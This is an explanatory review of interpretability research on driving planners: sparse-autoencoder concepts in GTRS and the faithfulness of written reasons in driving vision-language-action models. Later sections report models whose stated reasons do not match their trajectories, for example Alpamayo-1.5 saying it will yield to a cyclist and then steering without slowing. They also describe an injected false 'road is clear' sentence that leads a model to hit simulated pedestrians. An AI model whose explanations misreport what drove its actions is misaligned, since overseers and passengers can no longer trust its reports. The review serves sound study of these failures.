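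Motzkus and Bernhard chose the autoencoder with 256 units largely because its units tracked speed, acceleration and the driving command best. Larger autoencoders spread this information over more units, so an autoencoder's size partly determines whether a person finds one concept for speed or several fragments of it. Choosing by this measure also favours autoencoders whose units match concepts people already had in mind, so it may not be the best way to find unexpected concepts.

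Which type of autoencoder scores higher can depend on the measure. Tao and colleagues compared seven ways of decomposing activations on nine layers from three driving models. With the full training data, a Matryoshka autoencoder explained less of the variance than an ordinary top-k one (0.668 against 0.680), but did better on an index of eleven tasks, such as locating cars and telling red lights from green (0.567 against 0.540).

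### Active units and units that count

In the example with three units, the third has the highest activation but lowers the score, while the first has the lowest activation and raises the score most. A real case occurs in GTRS, where unit 162 responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was highly active, but it contributed negatively to the chosen trajectory because that trajectory went straight on. A list of the most active units would suggest that the planner chose to go straight partly because of a left turn, while a ranking by contribution shows that the unit counted against that choice.

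The contribution also depends on the trajectory, because the autoencoder runs separately for each candidate. When Motzkus and Bernhard switched from the best trajectories to ones likely to hit the car in front, the "car ahead" units had a much stronger influence on the two heads that predict collisions, which supports the units' name. Explaining only the winning trajectory would have missed most of this influence, since a winning trajectory usually avoids the collision.

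To find out which units affect which head, they first estimated each unit's influence as

αᵢ = ∂f/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − average of zᵢ)

where f is the head's output. This is gradient times input with the unit's average activation as the baseline. For the most promising units they then ran an intervention, replacing the activation with its average and recording how far the head's output moved. They kept a link between a unit and a head if it was strong enough relative to the strongest link for that head.

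The "car ahead" units influenced every head. But the test for influence was relative, so the strongest link always passes. If the test compared only these units, every head was certain to be linked to at least one of them. The calculation also used only the ten scenes that activated each unit most.

One of the links joins unit 58, another "car ahead" unit, to the head for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a car close in front often means an intersection or a red light, and conclude that the planner relies partly on this correlation instead of on the light itself. That may be right, but the unit could also be misnamed. If close cars and traffic lights usually appear together, the scenes that activate unit 58 most will contain both, and a person naming the unit from those scenes could easily pick the car and overlook the light.

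Editing the image could distinguish the two explanations. If unit 58 switches off when the car is removed but the light is kept, its name is probably right. Gagvani and colleagues made edits of this kind for their own planner, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. When they turned up the units that responded most to edits that should make a car stop, the braking changed in the expected direction 61 per cent of the time. The size of a unit's response correlated only weakly (0.17) with the size of its effect.

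Another reason the rule-keeping heads are hard to explain is that a high score can reflect the absence of something, while attribution methods work best on things that are present. The traffic-light head, for example, gives its highest score when there is no traffic light in the scene. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the scenes with the lowest scores. They also suggest that future planners predict violations and subtract them, so that a high output would correspond to something visible.

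### Switching off three units

The intervention started from unit 177, which had a negative influence on several heads. Motzkus and Bernhard thought this might indicate harmful behaviour. They added units 59 and 71, which also influenced several heads and whose activity closely correlated with that of unit 177. They then set all three to zero in every scene.

| | All units on | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
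| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Right driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The result is also better than the 0.524 that GTRS scored without an autoencoder. In the examples shown, the planner keeps to its lane instead of taking risky trajectories that would have covered more ground.

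This exchange raises the score. Progress accounts for 5 of the 16 points in the average, so losing 0.1 of it lowers the average by about 0.03. Staying on the drivable area is a multiplier on the whole score, so its rise from 0.746 to 0.875 would by itself raise the score by about 17 per cent. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' own results on Navhard, a difficult set of scenes, one version of GTRS made less progress than a simpler planner (0.73 against 0.84 in the real scenes) but scored higher overall (0.417 against 0.231).

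The NAVSIM score leaves out some of the harms of driving too cautiously. Tao and colleagues explain that it penalizes a car for hitting something in front of it or something stationary, and for some sideways collisions. A car that slows down too much and is hit from behind would not lose points for the collision.

Almost any change that makes the planner more cautious could therefore raise its score, whatever the three units represent. An engineer could test this by making GTRS equally cautious without an autoencoder, for instance by giving predicted progress less weight when the planner picks a trajectory. If the score rose as much, the original gain would be weak evidence of what the units represent.

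The planner also had a lot of room to improve. In Li and colleagues' tests, every version of GTRS scored at least 0.888 for staying on the drivable area, even in synthetic scenes with blurred and distorted images. Motzkus and Bernhard's version scored 0.746 with the autoencoder in place. The total scores are harder to compare because Motzkus and Bernhard say only that they used the NAVSIM evaluation data, and the scoring depends on the set of scenes. Navhard multiplies the score for a real scene by the score for its synthetic continuations, while *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes another standard set, navtest, that uses a single stage.

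### Does the gain support the explanation?

The intervention shows that the three units affect the choice of trajectory. It doesn't test whether they represent a particular concept, because the procedure that picked them didn't use concept names. A negative influence isn't evidence of a fault. A unit that correctly detects a trajectory heading off the road should lower that trajectory's predicted score, and switching the unit off would make the driving worse. Switching off these three units improved the driving score, so they were probably doing something else, but nobody has said what.

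The search and the intervention also used different baselines. The search replaced a unit's activation with its average, and the intervention replaced it with zero. If a unit's activation is 2 in nearly every scene, replacing it with its average barely changes it in those scenes, but setting it to zero lowers it by 2.

The differences between autoencoders are a further reason for caution. With every unit left on, the five top-k autoencoders gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552, a spread of 0.134, which is more than the 0.096 gained by switching off the three units. The largest of the five also beat the original planner, although nobody had identified or removed a harmful concept. Evidently, disturbing the numbers just before the scoring step can raise or lower the score by a large amount.

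Motzkus and Bernhard don't report what happens when they switch off three units at random. Testing twenty of the roughly 2.8 million possible sets of three, chosen at random and matched for how active the units are, would give a first idea of whether 0.593 is unusual. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar comparison with scrambled networks.

Motzkus and Bernhard also don't say which scenes they used to select the three units. If these included the scenes used for scoring, the gain is probably overstated, because some units will look harmful in any set of scenes by chance. The usual remedy is to choose the units on one set of drives and measure the score on another. Whole drives have to be kept apart because NAVSIM includes several moments from the same drive and sometimes the same place on different dates. They did separate the drives in one of their tests of the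 autoencoders, so they knew about the problem.

Tao and colleagues are more open about their selection. They chose 16 simulated collisions from the scenes used to fit their units, searched for a change to the activations that would prevent each collision, and tested the changes on the same scenes. In the runs used for the selection, 15 of the 16 changes removed the collision and 10 passed every check on the driving. When the researchers added two runs with different random noise, 11 removed the collision in all three runs and 6 passed every check each time. Succeeding three times is harder than succeeding once, but the drop shows that the runs used for selection can overstate how well a method works, even on the same scenes. The changes were also very large. In the two cases the paper presents in most detail, they were 10.3 and 2.5 times the size of the original activations.

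Gagvani and colleagues used better controls. They trained a small network to correct their planner's scores and measured how much this reduced the error of the chosen trajectory. The reduction was 3.44 per cent with the autoencoder's units as input, 2.74 per cent with the planner's raw activations, and 2.86 per cent with an encoder trained from scratch for this task alone. So the autoencoder helped a little, but about four fifths of the gain was available without it. Without these controls, a reader would have credited the concepts with the whole gain.

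### Would another autoencoder find the same concepts?

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a concept belongs to the planner, it should reappear when a new autoencoder is trained with another seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. For an autoencoder with 131,000 units on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

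Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two units as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). About 52 per cent of the units reappeared in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share but never removed it.

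Two autoencoders can describe the same scene differently without either making an error. Suppose x has two numbers, one for a car ahead and one for an intersection, and is (3, 1) for some scene. The first autoencoder has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and describes the scene as 3 of "car ahead" and 1 of "intersection". The second has (1, 1) and (1, −1), and describes it as 2 of "car ahead at an intersection" and 1 of "car ahead on an open road". Since 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1), both reconstruct the scene perfectly with two active units. An engineer using the first autoencoder might say that a "car ahead" unit wrongly affects the traffic-light score, while one using the second might see nothing odd.

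Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable units differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the layer's activations each time. Removing a set of stable units damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Stability also depended on k, falling from 62 per cent of units at k = 32 to 50 per cent at k = 80. Autoencoders that encourage sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed k were more stable, at 76 to 81 per cent, but explained less of the variance. Paulo and Belrose also found that top-k autoencoders depend more on the seed.

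A unit can have a readable name without being stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable units collapsed, but automatically written descriptions of the units could still score well.

These results come from language models, and a planner's autoencoder with 256 units may behave differently. The driving studies don't show whether it does, because Gagvani and colleagues and Tao and colleagues each used a single seed, 42, for their main autoencoders, and Motzkus and Bernhard report no repeats. Repeats would take little compute at this size. A follow-up study could train ten autoencoders on GTRS, select three units from each by the same procedure, and test each set on drives not used in the selection. If the removed directions covered the same region and the score rose every time, the gain would no longer depend on one autoencoder.

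## Written reasons from driving models that produce text and a trajectory

Motzkus and Bernhard had to find names for their planner's units, but some newer driving models generate an explanation in ordinary English each time they plan a path. In one scene, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 generated "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" and then output a trajectory. In 2026, several groups tested whether such sentences give the reason for the manoeuvre by replacing them and measuring how the path changed. The results depended heavily on the model. In the most detailed study, two of the four models changed their paths more when the text was missing than when it had a different meaning.

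### How text can reach the planner

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and often a text instruction, and outputs text and a trajectory. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a VLA with two parts. A language model that accepts images writes a short reason, called a chain of causation. A second network, the planner, then turns random noise step by step into accelerations and curvatures for about the next six seconds.

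The language model stores lists of numbers for every piece of the images, the motion history, the prompt and the written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the planner uses attention to read this whole store at once. The reason comes last in the sequence, so changing it does not change the numbers for the images. The planner can use the reason, but it can also get all its information from the images.

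*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to connect the text and the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reason, then continues the same sequence with codes for the car's movements. ORION answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision, then condenses everything into one list of numbers that a separate planner uses to generate the path. OmniDrive's planner doesn't receive the written reasoning, so editing the text could not change the path.

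Alpamayo-R1 learned to write reasons from examples that describe recorded drives. To write each example, human annotators and language models such as GPT-5 looked for possible causes in the two seconds before a driver's decision, looked at the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence linking the two. The model therefore learns to write what an observer would write about someone else's driving. This stage of training never compares the sentence with the model's own computation, and the paper acknowledges that the model's written reason and its trajectory can contradict each other.

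NVIDIA's engineers nevertheless expect the written reasons to make the model easier to interpret, and they also regard the reasons as part of how it works. On difficult scenes, the closest of the model's six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained without reasons. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model left the drivable area in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the version without reasons.

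### Causing the trajectory or accompanying it

Better driving doesn't show that a model's written reasons are faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. For instance, training a model to write reasons might improve the image features that its planner uses directly. When an annotator compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples, the version with further training often planned better paths even where its reasons were no better or were worse.

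Foutter and colleagues define two kinds of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the text to lie on the causal route to the trajectory. Let o be the images and motion history, z₁ a description of the scene, z₂ a justification, z₃ a decision such as "keep lane", and a the trajectory. In a fully faithful model, the probability of a particular text and trajectory would be

p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

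Each step depends only on the one before it. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the images show.

This standard is too strict for a real car. "Keep lane" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so a planner that received only those words could not stay in the lane. A more practical standard is that the text should determine which manoeuvre the car makes, while the images determine how the car carries it out.

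Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the description match the images, the justification follow from the description, and the trajectory carry out the decision. Any mechanistically faithful model would pass these checks, but so could a model that plans from the images and writes a suitable sentence alongside. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, calls this risk post-hoc rationalization. Telling the two kinds of model apart requires changing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

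### Editing the reasons

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean institute KAIST, let each model write its reason for a scene, then edited the reason and generated the trajectory again with everything else unchanged. Some edits removed the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with the same number of meaningless tokens. Others changed the meaning by having a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right", by negating the decision with a template, or by swapping in a decision from another scene.

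Any new wording might disturb the planner a little, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. For scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives average effects in metres on two sets of recorded drives, DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 scenes).

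| Model and dataset | Deleted | Meaningless tokens | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
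| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the meaning of the written reasons had on average 15.65 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, and changing the meaning had 3.26 per cent. AutoVLA's path did depend somewhat on meaning, since rewriting the decision moved it about a tenth as much as blanking the cameras did on PhysicalAI-AV. But rewriting the decision affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did.

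Rewriting the decision changed Alpamayo-R1's path strongly, while negating it had only a weak effect. If the path depended on the meaning of the text, both edits should have moved it, so something else about the rewritten sentences may have caused the change. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Its largest response, to a rewritten decision, was 19.46 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras.

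Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason moved the path barely more than paraphrasing it did, but changing the reason's meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. Both results make sense if, in these scenes, the images alone already lead to much the same path. The model can then plan from the images when the reason is missing, but a false reason conflicts with them and pulls the path away. Similarly, removing either the lane line or the kerb in the first section changed nothing while the other remained.

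The 19.46 per cent is not the text's share of the decision, because even a planner that followed its text perfectly would produce a small percentage for small manoeuvres. If an edit changed a half-metre nudge to the left into a half-metre nudge to the right, that planner's two paths would never be more than 1 metre apart, which is about 30 per cent of the 3.28 metres for blank cameras. Other edits changed a stop into driving on, which should move the end of the path by tens of metres if the planner follows the text. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint by only 1.97 metres on average, so unless such edits were rare, the text's influence was weak.

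### Does text about braking make the car brake?

An average distance doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text described. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested this with CARLA, a driving simulator. On an empty city street, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reason with a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian or a stationary car. The distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres for the pedestrian and 0.39 metres for the car. A sentence about accelerating raised it by 0.08 metres.

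Such changes add up when the car follows the altered plans. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less with the sentence about a stationary car than without it. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5's own reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it didn't finish any of its four runs. It finished every run with the sentence about accelerating.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real drives, so its cameras probably influence it less when the images are simulated. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds, but expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads.

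ORION's developers trained it on scenes from this simulator, so its results don't have that problem. The table shows how different texts changed the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds on the same empty street.

| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is in the lane, so slow down and stop | +0.187 m |
| The light is red, so slow down and stop | +0.220 m |
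| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | −0.426 m |
| The same text with the words shuffled | −0.417 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.818 m |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.716 m |

ORION planned to go farther when the text described a pedestrian in its lane. When it braked, it wrote that a stationary car ahead might affect the braking distance, but recommended maintaining speed. The text clearly affects the path, but through its length and wording, so a passenger who read it would learn nothing about why the car slowed down.

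Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of the text, which can make it less safe. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted a sentence saying the road was clear when there were obstacles in the simulated road. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for these obstacles when it wrote its own reasons. The false sentence had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, so the images can still outweigh the text when the obstacle is prominent enough. The test had only four runs of each kind, in a simulator unfamiliar to the model, but it shows how a mistaken reason could cause an accident.

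### A study that found no effect

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that the written reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, and they conclude that the reasoning is "ornamental". They inserted five false reasons in a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light. One called for emergency braking because the light had turned red, and others called for turning left or right. The five trajectories stayed close together, even when the researchers hid both the images and the motion history from the model.

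The difference in scale explains part of the conflict. Chembu and colleagues ran this experiment on one scene, while Manalu and colleagues averaged over 349 scenes, with three random seeds for each. An average shift of 0.64 metres could come from a minority of scenes with large shifts and many with almost none. Chembu and colleagues also describe their results by whether the plotted paths visibly fan out. At 10 metres per second, a six-second path is 60 metres long, so a shift of 0.64 metres is about 1 per cent of its length and easy to overlook on a plot.

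Neither point explains why the paths stayed together when the model had no images or motion history. The text was then the only description of the scene, so the paths should have spread out if the planner responds to text. The inserted text may never have properly reached Alpamayo's planner. Nguyen and colleagues showed that their replacement procedure worked. When they put the model's own reason back through it, the trajectory stayed exactly the same, while other sentences changed it. Chembu and colleagues report no such check for Alpamayo, although their procedure did visibly spread the paths of another model, OpenREAD, once its images were hidden.

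The two studies agree about deleting the reason. Chembu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path without it when the model still had the images and motion history. The other two studies are better evidence about changing the reason's meaning, because they used many more runs, had controls and found effects in two quite different settings.

### Does the text match the path?

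Manalu and colleagues also changed the images and let the models write new reasons. When a reason named a removable object, such as a parked truck, they used an image editor to erase the object from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. These counterfactual images are like those of STEEX and OCTET, but they test a written explanation. The researchers made them for 157 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons, 164 of Alpamayo-R1's and 104 of AutoVLA's.

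The new reasons never mentioned the erased object as still present, so the text depends on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original text gave a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. After the edit, the text gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason to nudge left, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occur.

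They counted matches for unedited reasons by taking every scene in which the reason specified left or right and checking whether the trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its reason in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

The endpoint is a poor test for small manoeuvres, however. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset within the lane to give an obstacle more room. After six seconds the car may already be back in the middle. Even if it isn't, the bend of the road can hide the nudge. A car that follows a curve of radius r for a distance s ends up sideways of its original heading by about

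s² / (2r)

At 10 metres per second, s is 60 metres. On a gentle right-hand curve with a radius of 500 metres, following the road takes the car 3600 / 1000 = 3.6 metres to the right. If the car correctly nudges half a metre to the left, it still ends 3.1 metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. The car would end up to the left only if the radius were more than 3.6 kilometres, which is an almost straight road.

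Alpamayo's reasons in the published examples are often about nudges. If most of the 155 scenes were of this kind, the test would give agreement near 50 per cent whether the model always did what it wrote or wrote "left" and "right" at random. AutoVLA's paths on DriveLM ended a median of 7.06 metres apart depending on whether the reason was for left or right, which suggests full turns, and the endpoint detects those easily. Counting turns, lane changes and nudges separately would show how much of the gap comes from the measure. A fairer test for nudges would compare the paths that the planner produces for "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene, because the curve of the road then cancels out.

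High agreement between the reason and the path does not show that one affected the other. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, and if the instruction is to turn left, the reason and the path may each follow it independently. At low speed, ORION's actions matched its text 96.5 per cent of the time when the text was about accelerating and 85.7 per cent when it was about slowing down. Nguyen and colleagues found ORION the most consistent of their three models on this kind of measure, but when they replaced its text, its path did not depend on what the new text meant.

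### Training text and trajectory to agree

NVIDIA's engineers tried to make the model's written reasons and trajectories agree by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. One reward comes from a large language model that grades each reason from 0 to 5 against a reference reason. Another comes from a program that converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and gives 1 point if they match the written decision and 0 if they don't. The table shows the results for a small version of Alpamayo-R1.

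| Training | Grade of the reason | Reason matches trajectory | Average error of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for the reason and for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only the written reason made it more plausible but less consistent with the trajectory. Adding a reward for agreement between the two fixed the inconsistency, at least by the measure used in training. But this reward is the same whether the trajectory depends on the text or the text predicts a trajectory that the model would have produced from the images anyway.

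The editing experiments offer some evidence that the training does more than this. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning. Negating a decision had an effect of 0.10 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.60 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. In the simulator, the sentence about a stationary car shortened Alpamayo-R1's planned distance by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.39 metres. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this final training, but Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger language model and more data. The reward for matching may therefore explain only part of the difference in these results.

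Chembu and colleagues suspect that the same reward harmed Alpamayo-1.5 by discouraging any reasoning that doesn't fit a typical trajectory. The model answered 36.9 per cent of their questions about causes in driving scenes correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family it builds on. Their evidence comes from three models with different rewards, and they did no retraining to test the idea. Guessing would have scored 45.8 per cent, and they counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the gap may come from trouble with the answer format.

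Foutter and colleagues rewarded a planner for consistency across five links: images to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to trajectory, and justification to trajectory. They trained a critic, named Pinocchio, to judge each link, and the reward was the logarithm of the critic's probability that the link was consistent. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, this planner passed all five checks 61.4 per cent of the time. A planner rewarded mainly for an accurate path passed 43.4 per cent of the time, and one rewarded using a language model's comparison of its reasons with expert reasons passed 57.5 per cent. The Pinocchio-trained planner's average path error was 4.32 metres, slightly worse than the other two planners' 4.17 and 4.28.

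Google's Gemini supplied the labels that trained the critic and also did the final scoring, which gives the critic's planner an advantage. On 100 reasoning traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of judgements, depending on the link. The checks are also purely behavioural, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could pass them all while computing its path without using the text. Editing the text, as Manalu and colleagues did, would show how much the path depends on it.

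They also tested whether their planner handled rare dangers better by using Gemini to add fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. The planner responded to the hazard in both its reason and its path, with the two properly linked, in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes that is about five successes against three. In one failure, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then planned to steer without slowing down.
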